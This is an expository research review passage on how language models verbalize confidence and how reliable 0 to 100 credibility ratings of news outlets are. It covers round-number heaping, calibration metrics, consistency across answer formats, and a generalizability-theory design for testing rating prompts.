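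The published results look consistent with such a calculation. Dividing each model's meta-d′ by its efficiency ratio recovers the d′ that the paper must have used. On the scale from 0 to 100, this d′ lies between 1.92 and 2.01 for all six models, although their accuracy ranges from 68 to 81 percent. The efficiency ratio is therefore essentially half of meta-d′.

Cacioli made the same mistake in an earlier version of his paper and withdrew the measure. He explains that taking both quantities from one table of confidence and correctness keeps the ratio near 1. Any remaining deviation from 1 reflects how much the spread of confidence differs between right and wrong answers.

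Without the ratio, the case for the 0 to 20 scale rests on its higher type 2 d′ and better calibration. The d′ result depends on thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95, which the researchers applied after converting all scales to run from 0 to 1, but these thresholds don't select comparable answers across scales.

| Scale | Counts as confident above 0.9 | Counts as confident above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
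| 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 to 20 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
| 0 to 50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0 to 100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

When answers cluster on a few values, a small change in the threshold can reclassify a large share of them. GPT-5.2 stated exactly 95 for 42.1 percent of its answers, and all of these count as confident under one threshold and unconfident under the other. Raising the floor of the scale can cause the same problem. An answer of 95 converts to 0.92 on the scale from 40 to 100 but to 0.88 on the scale from 60 to 100, so the same answer drops below 0.9. AUROC needs no threshold and would give a fairer comparison, but the paper reports it only for the standard scale.

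Calibration also seems better on the 0–20 scale. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Over the six main models, ECE was 0.10 on the 0–20 scale and 0.13 on the 0–100 scale. However, heaping makes ECE sensitive to how the researcher draws the bins. With ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU was 0.054 on the 0–20 scale and 0.082 on the 0–100 scale. With bins that each hold the same number of answers, it was 0.048 and 0.051. The same change of bins shrank the 0–20 scale's advantage for Maverick from 0.033 to 0.003.

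Models give fewer multiples of five when they rate their confidence from 0 to 20 instead of from 0 to 100. In GPT-5.2's ratings of its MMLU answers, the share of multiples of five fell from 94.2 to 61.3 percent. Part of that drop comes from the conversion itself, because 90 and 95 become 18 and 19, which aren't multiples of five. The 0 to 20 scale is a reasonable choice, but these results don't show that models express their confidence better on it.

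### Where the favourite numbers come from

Dai and Wang favour the explanation that models write round numbers because training text is full of them. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) note that "25 percent" appears about 5 million times in one large collection of training text, compared with about 1 million for 24 or 26 percent.

To test their explanation, Dai and Wang examined the probabilities that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B gave to the possible numbers just before the models wrote their answers. Multiples of five received 92.4 percent of the probability from Llama and 94.1 percent from Qwen on the scale from 0 to 100, compared with 67.3 and 69.8 percent on the scale from 0 to 20. These shares correlated at 0.93 and 0.91 with the shares of multiples of five in the models' answers.

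A high correlation was almost guaranteed, because the model draws its answers from these probabilities. The analysis confirms that the preference exists before the model writes anything, but it can't show where the preference came from. Showing that would require comparing each number's probability with its frequency in the training text. Frequency alone also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.2 favours 95, Maverick 90 and Gemini 100, or why a number as common as 25 isn't favoured.

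A learned habit of tending to give particular numbers for particular kinds of request fits the evidence better than a fixed preference for common numbers. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026), researchers asked five models for random numbers, with nothing to judge. Llama preferred the highest scores, Gemma both the lowest and the highest, and Qwen and Mistral the number 1. These preferences changed significantly when the researchers added a description of a rating task, which a fixed preference wouldn't explain.

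Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, estimated whether the confidence stated by open models was influenced more by training examples that resembled the question and answer or by examples that resembled only a request for confidence. The confidence-request examples more often had the greater influence in OLMo 2 13B, while the question-and-answer examples did in the smaller OLMo 2 7B. The method estimates influence from the model's gradients, without retraining it, and doesn't explain why a model states a particular number.

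Gemini's answers on a scale from 0 to 97 are better evidence that the number itself affects how often Gemini chooses it. When the top of the scale was 100, meaning absolute certainty, Gemini chose it for 68.4 percent of questions. If only the meaning of the top point affected its answers, Gemini would have chosen 97 about as often on the new scale. But 93.8 percent of its answers on that scale were multiples of five, so at most 6.2 percent were 97.

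Something similar happens when models grade texts. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini score the same answers on many ranges and compared the results with its scores from 0 to 5, converting all scores to a scale from 0 to 100. On a range from 6 to 7, 16 percent of scores differed by more than 10 points, compared with 81.5 percent on a range from 6.2 to 7.2. A judge that gave a perfect answer 7 instead of 7.2 would produce this kind of shift, because 7 converts to 80 instead of 100.

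Heaping could also accurately reflect how coarse a model's judgments are. A model that can distinguish only "sure" from "fairly sure" doesn't need 101 numbers, and people also round their answers, partly for convenience. Stated confidence does have some judgment behind it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found a signal in the model Gemma 3 27B that forms immediately after the answer, before the model states its confidence. When they replaced this signal with one from a question on which Gemma had low confidence, its stated confidence fell. The signal also accounted for differences in confidence that the probabilities of the answer's words could not explain.

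A model's stated confidence can leave out much of its internal information about confidence. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that six of seven small models stated a confidence of at least 95 percent in more than 87 percent of usable trials, although their internal information about confidence varied from question to question. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces part of the problem to a small group of internal components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Training after the initial stage may strengthen this tendency, but the study didn't compare models before and after that training.

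It is less clear how much finer judgment the round numbers hide. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B stated at most 12 different confidence values on each of four text classification datasets. Replacing each stated number with an average weighted by the probabilities of the possible digits produced at least 630 different values per dataset, but raised the average AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670. The gain should have been larger if the digit probabilities contained many fine distinctions between right and wrong answers.

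Both explanations therefore have some support. Habit seems to determine which numbers a model writes, while a coarse judgment limits how much using more of them would help. Ratings can also pile up without round numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 5 stood for "certain" and a model expressed certainty in 80 percent of the cases that called for uncertainty.

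### A cut-off at 90

Suppose a company uses Llama 4 Maverick to answer 1,000 questions like those in Dai and Wang's study. The system sends an answer straight to the customer if its stated confidence is at least 90 and otherwise passes it to an employee. About 356 answers have a stated confidence of exactly 90, of which about 281 are right and 75 are wrong.

If a programmer writes "above 90" instead of "at least 90", all 356 answers rated 90 go to the employee. The company avoids 75 errors, but the employee checks 281 correct answers unnecessarily. No other cut-off would catch some of these errors with fewer checks, because Maverick gave all 356 answers the same rating. A slight change of prompt that moved Maverick's most common rating from 90 to 85 would also send these answers to the employee, even if the cut-off stayed at "at least 90".

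Merdjanovska and colleagues found such a gap in real data. When Qwen3-32B judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, more than half of its stated confidences were exactly 95 percent. Discarding the least confident 23.6 percent of answers left an accuracy of 97.9 percent. To reach at least 98 percent, a user would have to discard 39.7 percent of answers, because no threshold existed between the two. Researchers can hide this problem by drawing a straight line between the available points on a graph, which includes thresholds that users can't choose. Correcting for that lowered the score of plain stated confidence from 0.758 to 0.713 on a measure of how accuracy improves as the user discards more answers.

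### Heaping in credibility scores

No published study seems to have counted how often a model gives each score from 0 to 100 when it rates the credibility of many outlets. The nine ratings of Reuters in Yang and Menczer's study fit the pattern, since they took only three values, but we can't tell from one outlet how common such values are across thousands of sites.

The closest systematic evidence comes from ratings of political texts. Licht and colleagues asked five models to rate texts from 1 to 9 for qualities such as the negativity of a campaign advertisement. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Other models' ratings clustered on different numbers, and none of the distributions matched the one the researchers derived from people's comparisons of pairs of texts. Agreement between the models was often moderate at best. These results show that heaping also occurs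 when models rate something other than their own answers, as they do when they rate credibility.

Credibility scores would probably cluster at more values than stated confidence does. Stated confidence is concentrated near the top partly because models get most of these questions right, whereas a list that runs from Reuters to Natural News should also produce low and middling scores. If one credibility score were nevertheless as common as Gemini's most common confidence value, 68.4 percent of outlets would share it. At least 47 percent of all pairs of outlets would then tie (0.684² ≈ 0.47), and the ratings could not show which outlet in those pairs is better.

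Cut-offs also tend to be round numbers. NewsGuard's is 60, so a model that often outputs 60 could place many outlets exactly on the cut-off.

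## The same confidence asked for as a number, a label and a bet

If a model is 95 percent sure of an answer, it should also pick a label such as "certain" when it has to describe its confidence in words, and it should accept a bet that pays off when the answer is right. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether five small models from the Qwen2.5 family were consistent in this way. The models have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and each one answered 500 questions from each of six sets, three on facts and three on mathematics. The researchers asked for confidence in three formats:

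- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels: certain, fairly confident, somewhat unsure, mostly guessing or no idea
- a choice to answer or pass, where a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and a pass scores 0

Before running the tests, Ghosh and colleagues set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 for every pair of formats.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
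| Number and bet | −0.069 |
| Label and bet | 0.247 |

No pair came close. The models even declined to bet slightly more often on answers they had given higher numbers, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation, from −0.111 to −0.030, excludes zero.

If the number and the label measured the same thing equally well, 0.126 would also be the reliability of each, and neither could correlate with anything else at more than about 0.35, the square root of 0.126.

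### Passing on an answer rated 90

The scoring rule determines when a model should bet. If p is the probability that its answer is right, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2.

Passing earns 0, so to maximize its expected score a model should answer whenever 3p − 2 is above 0, or p is above two thirds. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that with a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer, the break-even probability is λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 10 would raise it to 91 percent.

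The Qwen models gave a confidence of 90 or more for 13,121 of their 15,000 answers, yet passed on 26.8 percent of these. With a 2-point penalty for errors, an answer with a 90 percent chance of being right earns 0.7 points on average, so by the models' own estimates each of those passes gave up an expected 0.7 points or more. Caution would justify passing only if a model treated the 2-point loss as if it were a loss of at least 9, the penalty at which an answer with a 90 percent chance of being right breaks even.

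The contradiction shows that one of the two responses was wrong, but identifying which one requires an answer key. On 842 questions that Ghosh and colleagues used for a later comparison, the models were right only 28.15 percent of the time. At that rate, answering every question would lose 1.16 points per question on average. Many of the passes were therefore probably sensible, and the confidence ratings of 90 were too high.

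### How much the ceiling explains

One objection to these results is that the numbers hardly varied. Because 87 percent of them were 90 or above, there was little variation for another format to correlate with. Suppose a model gave a low number for 12.5 percent of its answers and a single high number for the rest, and declined to bet on 26.8 percent of all questions. Even if it declined to bet on every answer with the low number, the correlation between number and bet would be only 0.62. The real models could have exceeded this limit by using different numbers between 90 and 100, but 0.60 was still a demanding standard for the correlation between number and bet.

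The ceiling can't explain all of these results. It pulls a correlation towards zero, but doesn't make a positive one negative. It also doesn't affect the correlation of 0.247 between label and bet, which doesn't involve the numerical ratings.

But combining different models can reverse a correlation. If one model always states 100 and passes on the bet half the time, while another always states 90 and never passes, the combined data will link high numbers with passing, even though neither model's numbers are related to its bets. Each of the three coefficients covers all five models, so differences between models could account for the small negative value. One of the five was a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and it used essentially only two of the five labels.

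### Changing only the wording

Larger models gave much more consistent numbers when only the wording of the request changed. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 either to "rate your confidence in the answer between 0 and 1" or to give a confidence score from 0 to 1 along with the answer. Across 100 factual questions, the Pearson correlation between scores from the two wordings was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude. With web search turned on, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.86.

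These correlations are high but leave room for large changes in individual scores. If the scores have the same spread under both wordings, a correlation of 0.85 means that the differences between the two versions have a standard deviation about half that of the scores. A Pearson correlation is also unaffected by a shift in the overall level of the scores. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs, but Kale didn't report how well the scores agreed when the same prompt was run twice.

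Kale's results also show that a model's confidence can agree across wordings and still be inaccurate. Web search barely changed the agreement between wordings, but it made both models overconfident. Claude's calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.21.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested more variations on 11 models, most with 7 to 123 billion parameters. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of a model's confidence across prompts. It was 0.986 when they reworded the request for an answer (an average standard deviation of 1.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale) and 0.913 when they changed the request for confidence (8.7 points).

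The worst possible robustness score is 0.5, because confidence between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so 0.913 is less impressive than it sounds. One of the researchers' examples scores 0.5. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers to ten versions of a prompt asking which element has the symbol Ti, but it stated 100 percent confidence five times and 0 percent five times.

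Robustness and correlation can also disagree completely about the same data:

| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 90 | 95 |
| Question 2 | 95 | 100 |
| Question 3 | 100 | 90 |

No score changes by more than 10 points, and robustness is about 0.97. But the correlation is −0.5, so the wording changes which answers look safest. Scores bunched near the top of the scale lower correlations and raise robustness, so the 0.913 from Xia and colleagues and the 0.126 from Ghosh and colleagues can't be compared directly.

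### Whether the form matters more than the wording

Xia and colleagues varied both wording and form in the same models, which makes theirs the fairest comparison of the two. Their seven requests for confidence used three numerical ranges, different words ("probability", "confidence" and "certainty") and two versions of a list of 13 expressions, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Stated confidence correlated better between prompts with different ranges or words than between a numerical prompt and a list of expressions. This supports the idea that rewording a request affects stated confidence less than changing the form of the answer does. The test of wording is slightly flawed, because the printed prompt for "certainty" uses a range from 0 to 10, whereas the researchers describe it as 0 to 1.

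Larger models also kept their confidence more stable than those with 32 billion parameters or fewer, which had particular trouble when they had to choose a lettered option from the list of expressions. All the models in the study by Ghosh and colleagues were far below that size, so their low correlations may be weak evidence about GPT-5 or Claude. Kale's test changed only the wording for those two models. The gap between 0.126 and 0.85 therefore has at least two causes, model size and the kind of change tested, and running all three formats on GPT-5 would separate them.

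Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, ran a similar experiment on larger models, including GPT-4o and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each model answered a question, rated its confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. When deciding, it could see its earlier answer but not its rating, so it couldn't simply copy the rating.

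In these models, stated confidence did predict the decision, and its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for whether the answer was right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that stated confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, even after controlling for the models' answer probabilities. The near-zero correlation between number and bet in the small Qwen models is therefore not typical of all models. But large models can have the ceiling problem too. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, stated exactly 100 for more than 98 percent of its answers to one set of questions.

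Kumaran's results also give less reason to trust a number because it agrees with a bet. Kumaran removed the part of the label-based ratings that the models' answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance. Kumaran interprets this remainder as readiness to commit to an answer, but an error that affected both the rating and the decision to abstain would produce the same pattern. Under either explanation, a number and a bet can agree for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

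### Strong models that should have passed

Larger models don't reliably act on their stated confidence when a prompt specifies a penalty for wrong answers. Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. The models answered almost as often under the highest penalties as under the lowest, and their stated confidence barely changed.

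On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 51 percent. When a wrong answer carries a penalty of at least 10 points, the model should answer only if its confidence is at least 91 percent. Its decisions followed that rule 19 percent of the time. Across the ten models, the rate ranged from 12 to 62 percent, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

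These models answered when, according to their own numbers, they should have passed, which is the opposite of the small Qwen models' mistake. Model strength therefore can't fully explain the inconsistency between numbers and bets.

Wang and colleagues also applied the break-even rule for the models, using the confidence each model had stated. This improved every model's score, which suggests that the stated confidence contained information the models had not used. But all ten scores remained below zero, the score of a model that always abstains. Much of the improvement may come from answering fewer questions.

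### A bet depends on its wording

A model's bets, like its stated numbers, can change with the wording of the prompt, so they aren't a good standard for checking those numbers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told them to abstain if their probability of being right was below a stated threshold. With a threshold of 75 percent, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions. When Moon added one line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91 percent.

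With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent barely changed the abstention rate (−0.8 percentage points). Without the line, the rate fell by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should make a model abstain more. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence in the answer stayed the same. Such reversals affected 13.5 percent of questions on average and 40 percent in the worst case.

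Part of the problem is that small models don't apply the rule well even when someone tells them the probability. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better at that task. But understanding the rule evidently wasn't enough, because when they judged their own answers, the same increase in the threshold raised their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

One more sentence in the prompt could therefore have greatly changed the 26.8 percent pass rate in the study by Ghosh and colleagues. This makes the bet a weaker check on the numbers, but it doesn't make the numbers any better. If neither format gives stable results when its prompt changes, we can't use their disagreement to decide which one to trust.

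A bet on credibility also needs an outcome that settles it, which a claim can provide by being true or false. If a model earns 1 point for endorsing a true claim and loses 2 for endorsing a false one, it should endorse every claim it gives a probability above two thirds. An outlet rating of 70 can't be compared with such a threshold because it is not the probability of an event. The closest equivalent is to check whether a model relies on the outlets it rates highly, as Schuster and colleagues did with invented sources.

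### Good calibration without discrimination

Cacioli describes a hypothetical model that always states 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The Murphy decomposition, a method from weather forecasting, measures these two properties separately.

It starts from the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Sort N answers into groups by stated probability. If group k has nₖ answers, a stated probability of fₖ and a share oₖ of right answers, and the overall share of right answers is o, then

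Brier = Σ(nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability here means calibration error, so a low value is good. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, so a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right.

Ghosh and colleagues applied this to 842 questions for which they could compare several measures of confidence. The models answered 28.15 percent correctly, so uncertainty is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023. The first two rows of the table are invented for comparison, and the others are the study's results.

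| Measure of confidence | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 percent | 0.3825 | 0 | 0.5848 |
| Always 28.15 percent | 0 | 0 | 0.2023 |
| Five labels, recalibrated | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

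For the labels, the formula gives 0.0017 − 0.0316 + 0.2023 = 0.1724. The reported Brier score is slightly lower because the groups combine probabilities that are close but not identical.

The labels have the lowest calibration error of the three real measures, but also the lowest resolution, meaning they are the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. They account for 16 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 31 percent for agreement among sampled answers. A researcher who looked only at calibration would rank the labels first. However, measuring agreement takes about ten times as much computation because it requires sampling ten answers.

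The low calibration error was also measured after Ghosh and colleagues had converted the labels into probabilities and recalibrated them, and these probabilities rarely exceeded 50 percent. The models' raw numbers from 0 to 100, most of them at 90 or above, would look much more like the first row of the table. Comparing the first two rows shows that recalibration can remove the whole calibration error without adding any information about which answers are right.

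Even the labels' modest resolution may overstate how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers recalibrated separately for each combination of model and question set, and the question sets differed in difficulty. If two equally large sets had 10 and 50 percent right answers, a model that always stated the average for the set would achieve a resolution of 0.04, more than the labels did, without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one within either set.

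Xia and colleagues showed a related problem by simulating a confidence score that depended only on the question's difficulty, not on the answer. The score had almost perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.83. Real models' stated confidence also depended little on the answer. When a model gave two answers to the same question, its confidence in them differed by only about 6 points more, on a scale from 0 to 100, if the answers had different meanings than if they were equivalent.

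A model that rates claims could do the same with topics. If it gave every miracle cure a low score and every football result a high one, it might look well calibrated on a mixed set of claims, but its scores wouldn't help anyone tell which of two football results was invented. Researchers can detect this by applying the decomposition within each topic, but they can't use it to assess ratings of outlets, which have no true-or-false outcome.

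### A comparison that reverses

A common alternative to stated confidence is token probability, the probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) showed that which measure performs better can depend on the text that precedes the answer when a researcher measures token probability.

They tested five open models on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and whether the answer was judged correct. They then computed the token probability of the same answer in different contexts, including one with only the question and one with the original prompt, which had asked the model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct.

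| | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 |

Stated confidence therefore does better by 0.134 in one comparison and worse by 0.055 in the other. The better measure changed in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of those 13 the evidence was strong enough to rule out chance in both comparisons. The average token probability also rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so a cut-off chosen in one context would be useless in the other.

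The comparison could also reverse when measured by calibration error, again in 8 combinations. The averages don't show this because the changes in individual combinations cancelled out, leaving token probability with an average calibration error of 0.309 in one context and 0.308 in the other. The low probabilities after the bare question were always better calibrated when a model was right less than half the time, but the high probabilities after the original prompt were usually better calibrated when it was right more often.

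The bare question may be an unfair context, since the model did not produce its answer there. Kim and Kang's results partly support this. When they replaced the bare question with a prompt that asked for a short guess but not for confidence, the AUROC gap differed from the gap under the original prompt by only 0.050 on average, and no reversal was statistically clear. The wide swings came mostly from leaving out the instruction. But published studies have read token probabilities in different contexts, and some don't report which one they used, so their conclusions about which measure is better may not be comparable.

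Stated confidence also depended on how the answer was spelled. When Kim and Kang gave the model an answer to rate, it rated a correct answer in its standard spelling 11 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a correct answer in another accepted spelling, but only 6 points higher than a plausible wrong answer. If the same happens when a model rates claims, the spelling of a name could affect the rating more than whether the claim is true.

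## How to test a 0 to 100 credibility rating

Most experiments on model ratings change one feature of the prompt at a time, and many are about toxicity or confidence rather than credibility. A direct test would have several models rate the same outlets under many versions of the prompt, repeat each rating, and compare the results with a standard that doesn't come from a model.

### The study

Suppose a researcher selects 300 news outlets. A third have expert scores between 45 and 75, where most decisions about a cut-off fall, and many are small or new. With only famous outlets and notorious ones, the ratings would look more stable than they are. Every model rates every outlet under every combination of these conditions, which makes the design "crossed":

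- four wordings with the same meaning, such as "How credible is this outlet?" and "How far does this outlet deserve to be believed?"
- two sets of anchors, one describing only 0 and 100, the other also describing 25, 50 and 75
- three answer formats: a number alone, a number followed by an explanation, and an explanation followed by a number

Running each prompt twice on three models gives 144 ratings per outlet and 43,200 in total. Yang and Menczer collected more for their main comparison, in which nine models rated 7,523 sites (67,707 ratings). The order of the rating and explanation is worth testing because published prompts differ. Yang and Menczer's sample record puts the rating first, while a template printed by Wenzel Neves and colleagues has the model give its reasoning first.

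At least two experts should rate each outlet independently, so that the researcher can estimate how reliable the expert ratings are. New ratings also help because no model can have memorized them. A second test set could use claims that fact-checkers settled only after the models' training ended. The researcher would prompt each model for the probability that each claim is true, then check these probabilities against the verdicts.

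The prompts should let a model answer "don't know", and the researcher should count those answers separately. Adding 20 invented outlets would show how often a model rates something that doesn't exist. It would also help to choose the final prompt and cut-off using half of the outlets and test them on the other half. Lin warns that model ratings are so easy to produce that researchers can try dozens of prompts and report only the one that worked.

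Wordings of the rating prompt are hard to choose. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, notes that a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument, while nearly identical paraphrases hide the error the study is meant to find. He recommends having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used five prompts for a multiple-choice test. One left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers ran too long and were cut off. After he excluded that prompt, differences in wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance in the average test score. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off answers as wrong, the share would have been 70 percent.

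### What existing studies have covered

Wenzel Neves and colleagues came closest to this design for credibility. They crossed outlets, models, wordings and languages. Their total of 22,560 prompts works out to four rating questions per outlet, covering both credibility and political bias. But the credibility scales came from different human surveys, which asked about factual reporting, trustworthiness or quality, so scores on two scales could differ because the scales measure different things. The researchers also analysed consistency and accuracy separately and didn't estimate how much each factor contributed to the variation in scores.

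Missing answers were also a problem. Llama 3.3 always gave a valid label, but GPT-OSS at first refused 8.7 percent of prompts. Kishore deleted 3 percent of his simulated ratings at random, and his estimates barely changed. Real refusals could distort the results more because they aren't random. Models refuse to rate obscure outlets more often.

*Brand-as-Memory* compared five wordings, but on only eight outlets. Yang and Menczer tested far more outlets and models, but used one wording and one scale and didn't repeat their ratings.

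Credibility ratings need their own test, because results for one task are a poor guide to another. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested every combination of their models, scales and levels of prompt detail, but for sentiment and toxicity. They call the choice of model the dominant source of variance, but it had the largest effect on average bias only for sentiment. Changing the model shifted the average bias of sentiment ratings by 0.08 points on a seven-point range, compared with 0.06 for the scale and 0.05 for prompt detail. For toxicity, changing the scale shifted it by 0.19 points and changing the model by 0.15. Jo and colleagues found that the task explained 59 percent of the variation in how often texts changed category, and the model only 1.3 percent.

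### The dual-validity framework

Lin's "dual-validity framework" combines methods from psychometrics for working out what a score means with methods from causal inference for judging whether a study can show that one thing caused another. Stronger claims need more evidence. Someone who uses GPT-4o to sort outlets needs to show that the ratings are accurate and robust. Someone who claims that GPT-4o distrusts conservative media is describing the model itself and needs more evidence than that. A researcher also needs data from actual Republicans to claim that GPT-4o, in the role of a Republican, rates outlets as Republicans do.

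Each score in the crossed study both measures an outlet and serves as the outcome of an experiment on prompts, so the study needs both traditions. The psychometric framework requires evidence about the content of the question, the process behind the answers, the structure of the scores, their relation to other measures, and the consequences of using them. For a rating tool, the comparison with experts matters most. If the tool combines several criteria, such as accuracy and corrections, the researcher also has to show that the scores on those criteria are related as expected.

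To test whether a feature affects the rating, the researcher has to change that feature while keeping the others fixed, including the model version. If the provider updates the model between two rounds of data collection, the update could look like an effect of the prompt. Rerunning a prompt 1,000 times also doesn't provide 1,000 independent raters, because every rating comes from the same model.

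Changing one word in a prompt can alter more than the researcher intended. Lin describes an experiment in which a model simulated shoppers. When the price of a product rose from $5 to $8, the model treated other prices as having changed too, and purchases at first increased with the price. Similarly, "How unreliable is this outlet?" might suggest that someone has reason to doubt it. A lower credibility score under that wording could come from the hint rather than the reversed scale.

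### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests and human raters, estimates how much each condition contributes to the variation in scores. For one model, it treats a rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + outlet + wording + format + outlet × wording + outlet × format + residual.

The overall effect of a wording raises or lowers every outlet's rating by the same amount. The outlet-by-wording interaction is the part of a wording's effect that differs between outlets, so it can change their order. The residual contains everything else, including random variation between runs. A researcher first estimates the variance of each part, then calculates how reliable an average over several wordings and formats would be.

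Kishore uses a simulated example to show why rerunning a prompt isn't enough to test a rating's reliability. Three models use four prompts to score 120 requests written by learners of English. Repeated runs of the same prompt and model agree closely, with a typical coefficient of 0.93. But when other prompts and models count as equally acceptable, the reliability of a single rating is only 0.74. Running the prompt five times raises it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't show how real models behave.

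Messing applied the theory to real judgments of whether 141 chatbot answers were safe. The choice of judge model accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average safety score, while the overall effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5 percent. Another 12.4 percent came from the interaction between prompt and judge, which means the effect of wording depended on the judge. These percentages describe uncertainty in the average score and don't show how well the judges ranked individual answers.

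### A worked example

The variances in this example are invented. One model rates many outlets from 0 to 100, and the researcher is deciding whether to use the rating from one prompt or the average rating from twelve prompts, which combine four wordings with three formats.

| Source of variation | Variance with one prompt | Divided by | Variance with twelve prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets | 400 | – | 400 |
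| Outlet by wording | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| Outlet by format | 120 | 3 | 40 |
| Residual | 50 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Wording, overall | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Format, overall | 70 | 3 | 23.3 |

Only the interactions and the residual can change the order of the outlets. The coefficient for ranking is therefore

400 / (400 + 80 + 120 + 50) = 0.62.

Absolute scores also depend on the overall effects of wording and format, so their coefficient is

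400 / (400 + 80 + 120 + 50 + 30 + 70) = 0.53.

With twelve prompts, the coefficients rise to 400/464.2 = 0.86 and 400/495 = 0.81.

A ranking coefficient of 0.62 means that ratings from two prompts that differ in both wording and format would correlate at about 0.62. If the residual were entirely variation between runs, two runs of the same prompt would correlate at 600/650 = 0.92, because the outlet-by-wording and outlet-by-format effects would be the same in both runs. A researcher who only reran the prompt would think the ratings had excellent reliability. Averaging twelve runs of that prompt would raise the ranking coefficient only from 0.62 to 0.66.

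The variances also show that adding formats would help more than adding wordings. Doubling the formats to six would raise the ranking coefficient from 0.86 to 0.90, while doubling the wordings to eight would raise it to 0.88.

The researcher has to estimate the variances, and can't do so precisely with only a few wordings or formats. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports that simulated studies with three phrasings recovered the correct variances on average, but a single study's estimates can be far from correct. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses Bayesian estimates, which show how uncertain the coefficients are.

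Models can also be one of the conditions. If a product will always average the same three models, their particular judgments are part of the instrument. In Kishore's example, treating the models as part of the instrument raises the ranking coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure applies only to those three models and doesn't show how another model would rate the same texts.

### A bias that every version shares

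If every prompt leads the model to overrate famous outlets by the same amount, averaging the ratings across prompts will not reduce the error.

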